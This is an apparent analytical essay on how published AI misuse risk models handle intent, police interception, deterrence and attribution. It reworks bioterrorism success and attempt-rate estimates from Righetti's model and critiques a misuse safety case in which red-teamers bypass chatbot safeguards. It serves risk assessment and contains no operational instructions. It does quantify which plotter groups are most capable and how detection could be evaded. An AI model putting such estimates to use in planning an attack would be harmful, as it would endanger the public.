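# Criminal deterrence and detection in AI misuse risk models

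## What do AI misuse models count, and where does the chance of being caught come in?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that developed it. It ranges from scam calls in a faked voice to help with a cyberattack on a power grid or with making a biological weapon. AI companies, governments and independent researchers try to estimate how likely the most serious of these harms are and how much a new model adds to them, which bears on whether a company should release the model and with what safeguards. Most of this work concerns what a model enables a person to do. Criminologists who study crime prevention, by contrast, spend much of their effort on the chance that the police catch an offender and how that chance affects people who are still deciding whether to commit a crime.

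### Threat models and uplift

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and how likely they are to succeed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, a large AI developer, uses threat models. Its researchers look for plausible paths to severe harm, estimate the damage each would cause, and work out which capabilities an AI model would need, so that they can test for them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) sort possible paths by actor, target and type of attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. They discard the implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded military systems, and model the small number that remain in detail.

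Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with the tools they already have. For example, suppose 100 people who have never repaired a washing machine try to fix one in an afternoon with the manual and a search engine, and 40 succeed. Another 100 equally inexperienced people also get a chatbot, and 55 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. An uplift study is an experiment like this one, but with a task chosen as a proxy for a dangerous one.

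*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) sets up the same comparison for a lone actor facing one obstacle in a biological plot, first with a search engine and then with a search engine and a chatbot. Each attempt can succeed or fail, which gives four possible pairs of outcomes, and the chatbot changes the result only in the two pairs where one attempt succeeds and the other fails. The paper concludes that the chatbot probably helps, but that nobody has the data to say by how much, so a risk manager cannot tell whether the increase matters.

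Even if the 15-point uplift figure were precise, it wouldn't measure how many people own a broken washing machine or how many of them would try to fix it themselves.

### The usual product

To get from uplift to risk, analysts multiply. Murray and colleagues begin with three terms that are common in risk management: how often someone sets off a chain of events, how probable it is that the chain runs to its end, and how much harm follows. For misuse they split the frequency term in two, which gives a product of four:

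R = N × a × p × D

Here R is the expected harm per year, and

- N is the number of people in the group under study, for instance everyone with a certain level of training;
- a is the attempt rate, the share of that group who start a serious attempt in a given year;
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- D is the damage from a success.

Murray and colleagues define the attempt term slightly differently, as attempts per actor per year. That suits cybercrime, where one gang may attack many times. For an act that a person is likely to try at most once, the share of people who try it is a more natural measure, and that share is very small.

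Suppose N is one million, a is two in a million, p is 5 per cent and D is 100 deaths. Two people a year make an attempt, about one attempt succeeds every ten years, and the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If this is the situation without AI, it is the baseline risk. If a chatbot then raises p to 10 per cent, the expected harm becomes 20 deaths a year, and the extra 10 are the marginal risk. The expected harm would also double if p stayed at 5 per cent and a rose to four in a million. An uplift study can measure the change in p but not the change in a, because the experimenters recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

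Murray and colleagues separate actors from attempts for a similar reason. They say that AI could make attacks more attractive or let attackers work faster, and that experts estimate such effects better one at a time. The companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), therefore reports "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) separately from "volume uplift" (more attacks).

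### Where detection enters

None of the four variables represents the police, but detection affects their product before the harm occurs, in the plotter's decision whether to start, and after a first act.

**Interception** means stopping a plot before it does harm. An informant comes forward, or a supplier reports an odd order, and the police step in. Write i for the chance that this happens to a given plot, and s for the chance that the plot would have worked had nobody interfered. Then

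p = s × (1 − i)

Uplift studies measure something closer to s, because laboratory volunteers do not have to avoid detection. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, distinguishes laboratory success from operational success for much the same reason. The gap between s and p matters most where the interception rate is already high. A fall in i from 30 to 25 per cent increases the number of plots that get through by about 7 per cent, while a fall from 95 to 90 per cent doubles it.

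**Deterrence** lowers the attempt rate and comes in two forms. In deterrence by punishment, people hold back because they expect to be caught and punished. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological research, distinguishes the certainty of punishment (how likely it is) from its severity (how heavy it is). Certainty depends on several probabilities, including the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction given arrest. Nagin sees no reason in principle why equal changes in different probabilities should deter equally. Arrest can do harm by itself, since friends and family may turn away and the offender may lose a job or position whatever the court decides.

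The variable c is the plotter's own estimate of the chance of being caught and punished. This estimate matters because a detection method that nobody knows about can intercept plotters but cannot deter them. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) likewise states that police deter crime when they strengthen the perception that offenders will be caught. The elasticity ε is the percentage change in offending that follows a 1 per cent change in c. If ε is −0.5, a 10 per cent rise in c (from 50 to 55 per cent, say) lowers the attempt rate by about 5 per cent. If ε is zero, the rise has no effect on the attempt rate. Nagin concludes that, for ordinary crime, the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether people who plan a massacre respond at all.

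Deterrence by denial works by making people expect an attempt to fail. Someone who thinks the weapon is beyond them, or that the police will stop them first, may never begin, even if they don't fear prison. The chance of interception, i, can therefore reduce harm both by stopping plots and by discouraging people who expect to be stopped. Beliefs about the chance of success, s, also affect whether people try, so uplift can increase harm in a second way. A chatbot that makes a task look feasible may raise the attempt rate as well as the success rate. It could raise only the attempt rate if the task looks feasible but isn't.

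Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that institutions prevent deliberate harm by making it "impossible", as when police intercept an attack, or "undesirable", as with the threat of prison. Their "impossible" category covers actual interception, so deterrence by denial, which relies on attackers expecting to be intercepted, falls somewhere between the two.

**Arrest after a first act** depends on attribution, which means identifying who was responsible. Imprisonment then prevents whatever the offender would have done next, an effect that criminologists call incapacitation. Let r be the chance of arrest after each act, and suppose the offender would otherwise commit m acts. The expected number of acts is

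(1 − (1 − r)^m) / r

For someone who would otherwise strike ten times, raising r from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the expected number of attacks from about 6.5 to about 2. When m is 1, as with a single catastrophic act, the formula gives 1 whatever the value of r, because any arrest comes after all the harm is done and there are no further attacks to prevent. Leaving r out could therefore make an estimate for ransomware gangs badly wrong, but an estimate for one-off mass killing would not miss any prevented repeat attacks.

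Two qualifications apply. First, attribution also contributes to c. If plotters judged their chances correctly and punishment always followed arrest, then for a plot that would otherwise succeed, c would equal i + (1 − i) × r. With i at 30 per cent and r at 80 per cent, c is 86 per cent, most of it from arrests after the event. The threat of punishment can therefore be strong, for people who fear it, even when few plots are intercepted. Second, people who aim at catastrophe may fail first. Righetti notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with biological agents before it turned to sarin, a nerve gas. Arrests after one of those failures could have served as an interception of the later attacks.

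### Two statements about AI and detection

The suggestion that AI might change these quantities predates the current chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed anonymity and psychological distance among the properties of AI that matter for security. Their example is an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun, and so need not be at the scene or look at the victim. They inferred that some people would become more willing to attack, and that attacks would become harder to attribute. In a fictional scenario from the report, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills a finance minister, and investigators can trace the robot only as far as the shop that sold it.

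In the notation above, anonymity lowers r and therefore c, while psychological distance raises a even if c does not change. The evidence for both effects is thin. On distance, Brundage and colleagues point out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and they reason that greater distance could have a large effect on potential attackers. But the after-effects of killing on people who did it as a job are only indirect evidence of a civilian's willingness to start an attack. The case for anonymity rests on machines that act away from their owners, and it does not obviously apply to someone who types questions into a chatbot whose operator can keep the conversation.

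Seven years later, Shah and colleagues listed "decreased detectability" as one of four ways in which AI could disrupt the institutions that now prevent severe harm. They write that AI could help people evade surveillance, which would make bad actors less likely to be caught and so weaken the incentive against causing harm. They acknowledge that AI may also help to counter evasion, and they call the balance "somewhat unclear".

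The two works Shah and colleagues cite for the first claim are much narrower than the claim itself. In *DeepDGA*, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016) trained a neural network to generate internet domain names like those malware uses to contact its operators, making them progressively harder for an automated detector to recognise. They then tested whether training detectors on these names would make them more robust, which is presumably why Shah and colleagues also cite the paper for the counter-claim. The other work, from 2018, shares two of its authors and is about getting malicious files past machine-learning detectors. Shah and colleagues may well be right about offenders, but these works do not show it, because they study how software and addresses escape detection, not how people do.

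They also expect a bad actor to depend less on help from other people as AI automates more tasks. Any accomplice might talk, so a plot with fewer helpers may have a lower i too.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will reinforce the trend towards lone-actor violence but also strengthen state counterterrorism, often putting privacy and civil liberties at risk.

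### Neglected, and in which direction?

Some risk models do count intent. Righetti's model has a separate rate for radicalisation, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats intent as a component of threat, along with capability and control. Murray and colleagues mainly criticise AI companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk, and which they say often miss the behaviour of threat actors. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) likewise urges the labs to consider the probability of threats as well as their magnitude. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* includes intent but gives it little attention. Forming malicious intent is the first of its six steps, but its illustrative ratings treat that step as needing little time, money or knowledge, and the analysis moves on to the technical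 steps.

It is also unclear whether a fuller count would raise or lower the estimates. Interception and deterrence both reduce harm, but an attempt rate taken from the historical record already reflects deterrence, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Such an estimate can still miss changes caused by AI, which may alter i, c and r as well as s. Suppose a model doubles s. If it also leaves evidence that raises interception from 30 to 65 per cent, the two effects cancel exactly. If it instead helps plotters hide, and interception drops from 30 to 10 per cent, expected harm rises by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 2, even if the number of people who try stays the same. The open questions are whether the published estimates really do neglect these terms and whether counting them would raise or lower the estimates.

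## How do published risk models treat detection and intent?

Righetti's model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, includes a number for every step from the population of possible attackers to the deaths they might cause. It covers only one scenario, in which a single person or a group of at most five, acting without direction from an organisation or state, builds a known virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

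### Six numbers and three groups

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education who could also afford the equipment;
- laboratory success, the share of them who could build the virus if they had the equipment and the police did not interfere;
- operational success, the share of those who would also manage it in the real world;
- the attempt rate, where an attempt means at least a month of effort;
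- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which he puts at 20 per cent;
- the deaths from an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

Laboratory success, operational success and the chance of an epidemic together make up p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The first four quantities differ between three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and other people with enough money. The table shows Righetti's central estimates without AI and, after the arrow, in a scenario where AI passes two tests. In the first test, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of STEM graduates to build an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, it helps them write an attack plan that a panel of judges grades as satisfactory.

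| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% → 67% | 26% → 26% | 26% → 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release per year (product of the rows above) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

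Adding up the bottom row and multiplying by 20 per cent gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16 per cent without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations to account for uncertainty, and reports 0.15 per cent without AI (90 per cent interval 0.02 to 1.4) and 1.05 per cent with it (0.15 to 12.75). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. They reach 52,000 in a further scenario where AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses, with detection and attempts unchanged.

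Intent matters a lot in Righetti's model. He names the attempt rate among biologists as one of the two main sources of uncertainty in the baseline, along with how bad the worst epidemics could be. His interval for the attempt rate runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk but only about a fifth of the risk in the AI scenario, where STEM graduates contribute 60 per cent, so police who wanted to stop such plots would have to look for different people.

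### Where the police come in

In Righetti's model, operational success covers obtaining the materials, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti rates avoiding the police as low to medium in difficulty, partly because the authorities have little oversight of private laboratories. He gives no separate figure for interception. A plot counts as an operational failure whether the plotter's freezer breaks down or the police arrest him, so readers can't work out i, the chance of interception, from the published rate.

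One of Righetti's rough checks treats the four obstacles separately. He gives each a 30 per cent chance of defeating a plotter, so about a quarter of plotters get past all four. But the 30 per cent comes from a general table of human error on complex, unfamiliar tasks, not from evidence about policing. His other checks do use the record of past plots and crimes.

The 67 and 26 per cent in Righetti's results tables are the shares of biologists and novices who would succeed operationally, although the row is labelled "% would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The label would mean that trained biologists fail more often than novices. Righetti argues the opposite in the text, since a biologist has a more plausible reason to order biological supplies. Of about 33,000 biologists who would succeed in the laboratory, he counts 22,000 who would also succeed operationally, which is 67 per cent.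 If the label were right, the AI scenario would contain roughly 3.1 million people able to carry out the attack, instead of the published 981,000.

The rate for novices is also inconsistent. It is 26 per cent in the detailed tables, 33 per cent in the summary table and 50 per cent in the text. Using 50 per cent would raise the AI scenario from 1.1 to about 2 per cent a year.

### Why AI leaves operational success unchanged

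Two capabilities define Righetti's AI scenario, and one of them is operational help, which includes help with avoiding detection. Yet he leaves his estimate of operational success unchanged because of a selection effect he describes in a footnote. Without AI, the one STEM graduate in a hundred who could build the virus is probably unusually able or persistent, and so better than most at the practical side too. With AI, eleven in a hundred could build it, and most of the extra ten are more ordinary people. Their lower ability reduces the average chance of operational success, AI's help raises it, and Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

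The selection effect is plausible, but Righetti estimates neither its size nor the size of the help AI gives. The amount of help his assumption implies depends heavily on which of his success rates one uses. He puts operational success among novices in general at about 20 per cent. If the extra ten are typical novices, AI needs to raise their rate only from 20 to 26 per cent for the effects to cancel, or from 20 to 50 per cent if the figure in the text is the right one. The test of operational help would not settle the matter, because it has judges grade a written plan on the choice of virus, how to obtain it and how to release it, and Righetti does not list evading the police among the things to grade.

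AI could also make plotters easier to catch, for instance if a company notices their conversations with it. Righetti leaves this out because he wants to estimate the risk before anyone adds safeguards, so that decision-makers can judge what safeguards are worth.

Righetti's model also does not account for how a plot's length affects its chance of detection. He estimates that of people who put in one month, 32 per cent continue to three months, 16 per cent to six and 8 per cent to twelve, so about half drop out each time the duration doubles. He uses these figures to estimate laboratory success. A longer plot also gives suppliers, neighbours and the police more time to notice it, but he gives each group of plotters a single operational success rate whatever the duration. If AI shortens the work, his calculation therefore includes the extra people who finish but not the shorter time in which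 they could be noticed.

### Why the attempt rate doubles

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for STEM graduates and for the third group because more people may try if they know that AI makes success much more likely. This is deterrence by denial in reverse, since AI weakens the expectation of failure that held some people back. The factor of two is a judgement. Without it, the AI scenario comes to about 0.7 per cent a year, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase.

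Righetti recognises that ability and willingness multiply each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when he raises only their attempt rate, to one in a million. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000. He therefore suggests that later work link the attempt rate to laboratory success in a formal sub-model. In his example, someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 per cent chance.

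Righetti proposes a link only to success in the laboratory, but the same sub-model should also include the expected chance of interception. A person who weighs the chance of success should consider the risk of arrest as well as the risk of a failed experiment, since either would ruin the plan.

Righetti lists several reasons to think very few people would try to cause an epidemic: most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want deaths, a virus could kill their own side, and the method is difficult and untried. He does not include fear of arrest or punishment. That omission may be right if people this extreme don't care about prison, but he doesn't make that argument. His estimates still reflect some deterrence because he relies mostly on how often people have attempted comparable acts, but he has no way to adjust the attempt rate if AI makes capture more or less likely.

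### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent (0.01 to 1) without AI and 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3) with it. For the six experts alone, the medians were 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. These medians are close to Righetti's own result, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers, which he acknowledges may have anchored them.

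The reviewers' comments are more informative about detection than their medians. One reviewer was "unconvinced" that operational success was useful to estimate, and four others made the same point. Another did not know how to estimate it for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because the two kinds of success were "too intertwined". A third objected that a good scientist "may be terrible at operational security issues", which directly challenges Righetti's upward adjustment for able people. On the attempt rate, one reviewer rejected an increase for the AI scenario as "too speculative", while another expected a rise in every group. No reviewer mentioned punishment in the comments Righetti published.

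### An earlier chain of steps

One framework Righetti builds on comes from Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper, *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an attacker must get through a series of steps between intending a biological attack and carrying it out. More powerful actors are rarer but more likely to get through each step.

Whether weak or strong actors pose the greater danger depends on the number of steps in an attack. Suppose a weak actor has a 50% chance of passing each step, a strong actor has a 90% chance, and weak actors are 100 times as common. With ten steps, a strong actor is about 360 times as likely to succeed, so an attack would more probably come from a strong actor. With two steps, a strong actor is only about three times as likely to succeed, so an attack would more probably come from one of the many weak actors. A tool that removes steps therefore matters most for weak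 actors, which is also the pattern in Righetti's AI scenario.

Evading the police could be one of the steps, but it fits the model badly because actors with more skill and money are not necessarily better at staying hidden. A state programme or rich organisation has more of both than a loner, but it has more members who might reveal the plan. The model also leaves out people who never form a plan, whatever the reason, because its chain of steps begins with intent.

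### Cybercrime models

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to work from records of real ones. In February 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that an assessment should cover which attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it, as well as what the model can do. Adoption is part of attackers' behaviour, but it is separate from deterrence, because a gang that switches to AI may be no more or less afraid of the police than before.

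Swanda also co-wrote the nine cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues published that December. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. Each model multiplies the four factors described earlier. Human experts, or language models standing in for them, estimate the value of each factor that goes with a given AI score on tests of hacking skill. The number of attackers and the number of times they try can therefore both rise with AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor was the main cause of the added risk across the nine models.

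The estimates of attempts are weak, though. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates before and after discussing them. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the damage caused than about the probability of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, attackers' behaviour is among the least certain parts of the model.

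Murray and colleagues model detection as part of the attack itself. They take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, including evading defences. In some scenarios they leave this tactic out or set its probability of success to 100 per cent to avoid counting the same obstacle twice, because an attacker who succeeds at the other steps must already have got past the defences.

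The defences in this model are the victim's own. A company that detects an intruder and locks them out stops one attack, but the intruder can try another company the next day. Arrest would also prevent the later attacks, but none of the model's four factors represents it. It could affect the result only through the number of actors or attempts. This is a serious gap in a model of gangs that attack repeatedly.

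### Bans and police reports in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose chatbot could help novices to cause large-scale harm. The developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, bans them if they carry on, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after a member of staff has looked at them. So the safety case includes detection by the AI company itself, which Righetti leaves out. The difficulty is in how it enters the calculation, which is

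risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer. Suppose a novice with an unprotected chatbot needs 30 days to get the necessary answers and use them, and getting around safeguards takes another 30 days. With safeguards, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of plotters give up each time the duration doubles, as Righetti estimates, only half as many will persist for 60 days as for 30.

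Clymer and colleagues also convert account bans into time. In their method, the developer hires testers to attack the safeguards. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their time instead of closing the account. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the testers are not allowed to use.

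The formula has no term for reports to the police. An arrest stops even a patient attacker, and a delay of a few days or weeks represents that poorly. The formula also omits deterrence, because Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the chatbot affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The result therefore doesn't change if some people never start because they know the company reports people, or if others start because the chatbot makes the task look easy. Clymer and colleagues keep the rate of attempts fixed even when they simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards, although news of an easy way in might attract more people.

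Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Leaving out reports to the police and the fear of being reported overstates the risk. Assuming a fixed number of attempts does so only if the developer sets the number high enough to include attempts by people whom the chatbot would encourage.

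### AI companies' own frameworks

Murray and colleagues describe the typical company framework as a set of if-then rules, in which the company adds certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Without an estimate of the risk, the company can't say how far the safeguards reduce it. These rules also don't include the rate at which people attempt misuse, so they can't account for deterrence lowering that rate, even if the company bans and reports users in practice. The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues does discuss police interception and the threat of prison as protections against misuse, but it doesn't quantify their effect.

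OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold for severe harm, which Righetti reports as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He concludes that his AI scenario qualifies, since 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, at about $8.75 million each, amount to roughly $100 billion. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths and about half that sum. Both estimates depend directly on how many people attempt an attack and how many the police stop, which a test of the model's biology knowledge does not measure.

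### Is "neglected" fair?

The charge is mostly unfair for intent. Righetti, Murray and colleagues, and Clymer and colleagues all include a term for the number of attempts, though they lack good evidence about its size. The charge is about half right for interception. Righetti combines interception with other failures and then assumes that AI makes no net difference to it, while Clymer and colleagues treat it as a delay. The charge is right for deterrence by punishment, because none of the three formulas makes the number of attempts depend on the chance of being caught. An analyst who learned that AI had halved or doubled that chance would have to change the attempt rate by hand.

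## How rare are people who would attempt mass killing and could carry it out?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever started an epidemic, so analysts cannot estimate the rate of attempts by counting past cases. They instead look for a reference class, a kind of event that resembles an attempt to start one and has happened often enough to count. The estimate depends heavily on which class they choose, because a plot to build a virus resembles a mass shooting in some ways and a doomsday cult's weapons programme in others.

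Righetti's threshold of a month's effort excludes people who only tell a survey that a pandemic would be good for the planet, and even people who would start one only if they could do it by pressing a button.

### Reference classes

The table shows the main classes in his report. A million person-years can mean a million people over one year or 100,000 people over ten.

| Reference class | Cases and population | Rate per million person-years |
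| --- | --- | --- |
| People with degrees who pursued biological agents, 1993–2024 | about 6.5 among 21 million | 0.01 |
| Plotters who might have chosen an epidemic agent, 1970–2024 | about 2.5 among 21 million | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since 1945 | 32 among 175 million | 0.0025 |
| US public mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 158 among 250 million | 0.015 |
| Murder-suicide attempts by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 among 333,000 | 0.3 |
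| Extreme belief × share of believers who act | calculated | 0.0005 |

The closest match to this group is the record of people who pursued biological agents. One database lists 13 such cases, excluding toxins, and Righetti assumes that half involved someone with a degree, which gives a rate of about 0.01 per million graduates per year. Most of these plotters would probably not have wanted a contagious virus, but other plots never came to light, and he assumes the two errors cancel. In his main text, he gets the same 0.01 from only two cases in 30 years, which is a mistake. Twenty million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so two cases would give a rate of about 0.003.

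The two cases come from Rose Hadshar, a researcher who read the histories of past plots and judged whether the plotters would have chosen an epidemic agent if that had been feasible. She found one strong case and six possible ones. The strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, a group too large to meet Righetti's own definition of a lone actor.

The assassination figure contains a bigger error. The main text gives 32 plots in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But 175 million adults over almost 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, so 400 million is roughly the number of person-years per plot. The appendix gives the correct rate, 0.0025 per million, which is more than 30 times lower. At 0.1 per million, people who try to start epidemics would be six or seven times as common as public mass shooters in the US, whereas Righetti thinks they are at least ten times rarer.

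For the last row, he uses the size of online forums and the volume of internet searches to estimate that 450,000 Americans hold misanthropic, apocalyptic or radical environmental views whose extreme version might justify an epidemic. He then multiplies by the share who would hold the violent version, the share of those who act on it in a given year, and the share of acts that would aim at a pandemic. He bases his estimate of how many act on other movements. For example, about 450,000 Americans on the right tell pollsters that political murder can be justified, and there are about 20 far-right attacks or plots a year, or one for every 22,000 such people. The result is one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years, with a 90 per cent range from 120 million to 38 billion. He expects this rate to be too low, because some attackers have no ideology.

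His report's appendix averages the counts of incidents with the estimate from beliefs and arrives at one attempt per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million. His model uses higher rates, 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.01 for people without a science degree. If 0.001 replaces both, and the rate still doubles when AI helps, the chance of an epidemic in his AI scenario drops from 1.1 to about 0.3 per cent a year. Trained biologists, whose rate stays at 0.3 per million, then account for most of the remaining risk again. The choice between the appendix's rate and the model's rates therefore affects the estimated risk more than most of what an uplift study could find.

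### Who keeps going

Few people who start a plot would continue for long. Righetti assumes that half of plotters give up with each doubling of effort, so of those who put in one month, a share of 1/t would still be working after t months. Hadshar looked at 13 plots involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials and judged that at least 46 per cent had lasted three months and 23 per cent a year. Of 14 lone-actor plots since 2001, mostly with explosives, 67 per cent lasted three months but only 7 per cent a year. As a check, Righetti also looked at dieters and people with New Year's resolutions.

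The data are biased in both directions. Someone who gives up after three weeks rarely gets into a database, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. But many of the recorded plots stopped because the police arrested the plotter, who might otherwise have carried on. A model with a separate term for interception would therefore count some arrests twice, because the drop-out curve already includes them.

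Righetti illustrates why early help matters with an example of ten people who each work for one month, two of whom go on to three months. One month allows a single try with a 10 per cent chance of success, while three months raise the chance to 50 per cent. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three months' work into one, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5. The 50 per cent figure depends on people learning as they go. If each try had the same independent 10 per cent chance, three tries would give a 27 per cent chance, and AI would raise the expected number of successes from about 1.3 to 2.7.

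The forecasters Righetti surveyed put a STEM graduate's chance of laboratory success at 0.8 per cent after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Combining these estimates with the 1/t curve gives an average of about 1 per cent, more than half of which comes from the 8 per cent of plotters who last a year. If AI doubled the chance of success for those people alone, the average would rise to about 1.5 per cent. If AI instead let a beginner achieve in one month what now takes a year, the average would be at least 7 per cent. A model that is useful mainly to people already six months into the work would therefore help very few plotters.

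### The objection from idle expertise

Skilled people rarely carry out biological attacks, which suggests that something other than a lack of skill holds people back. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. David Manheim, a researcher interviewed for the article, says most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy".

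People who do want to kill also have a reason to avoid biological weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports that biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience regard them as bad weapons. They say an attacker can't time or aim a virus, and a gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes planning a bombing easier too, so it may not change the comparison.

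The lack of attacks proves more if many people could have attacked. Olvera gives two estimates of how many people in the US could have. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimates 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimates 40 to 70. They disagree about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

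A steady population of 20,000 capable people over 25 years gives 500,000 person-years. If none of them tried to start an epidemic in that time, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 / 500,000, or 6 per million a year. That limit is 200 times the rate Righetti uses for STEM graduates. With Montague's figure, the limit is around 2,000 per million a year, which excludes almost nothing.

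The experts' record shows that the motive is rare, but not how rare. The difference between rare and extremely rare hardly matters while few people have the skill. At 0.03 attempts per million people per year, 20,000 experts would produce one attempt in about 1,700 years, but 20 million people would produce six in ten years. The record also doesn't show why the experts hold back, and some might be afraid of arrest.

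### People who want humanity gone

Kaufman (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, accepts that the historical record is mild but argues that it is the wrong evidence for judging this risk. Kaufman, who works on the early detection of engineered pathogens, says past terrorists used terror as a political tool. He says a few other people think the planet would be better without humans, or that ending all suffering would justify ending humanity. They don't attack because a bomb would add to the suffering without ending humanity. In his view, they are missing from the statistics because nobody has yet had a weapon that could achieve their aim, and cheaper biotechnology and AI could change that.

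The philosopher Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that ordinary terrorists would not want to wipe out humanity, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted Northern Ireland, and Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East. Torres lists the exceptions: believers in a purifying apocalypse, some radical environmentalists, "negative utilitarians" who hold that reducing suffering is all that matters, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many as possible before they die.

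Righetti reviewed 15 cases that Torres had collected and accepted about three as close to the kind of person he was looking for. He estimates that between 0.5 and 3 people with STEM degrees would try to cause an epidemic in a 20-year generation, or 0.001 to 0.007 per million. This rate is higher than his estimate based on beliefs but well below the 0.03 in his model.

But if these people are interested only in a weapon that could kill everyone, as Kaufman argues, the virus in Righetti's model should not tempt them either. It is a known influenza virus with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. Torres similarly argues that a negative utilitarian would avoid a weapon likely to leave many people alive and suffering. Counting people who want to kill everyone would raise estimates of extinction risk much more than estimates for Righetti's scenario, unless they wrongly believed that the virus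 would kill everyone.

Others want something short of human extinction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates attackers' aims from their motives and distinguishes between killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a great war and causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent bombs by post for 17 years, wanted industrial society to collapse but did not want humans to go extinct, so an epidemic might have served his aim.

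People with such beliefs also probably don't always wait for the perfect weapon. In May 2025, a man who thought that human life should not be created bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and killed only himself. Kaufman wrote that such people "probably" wouldn't be interested in smaller attacks, so one case does not refute him. But his explanation for their absence from the record depends on most of them being patient and consistent, and he offers no evidence that they are.

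### Hidden attempts, imitation and insiders

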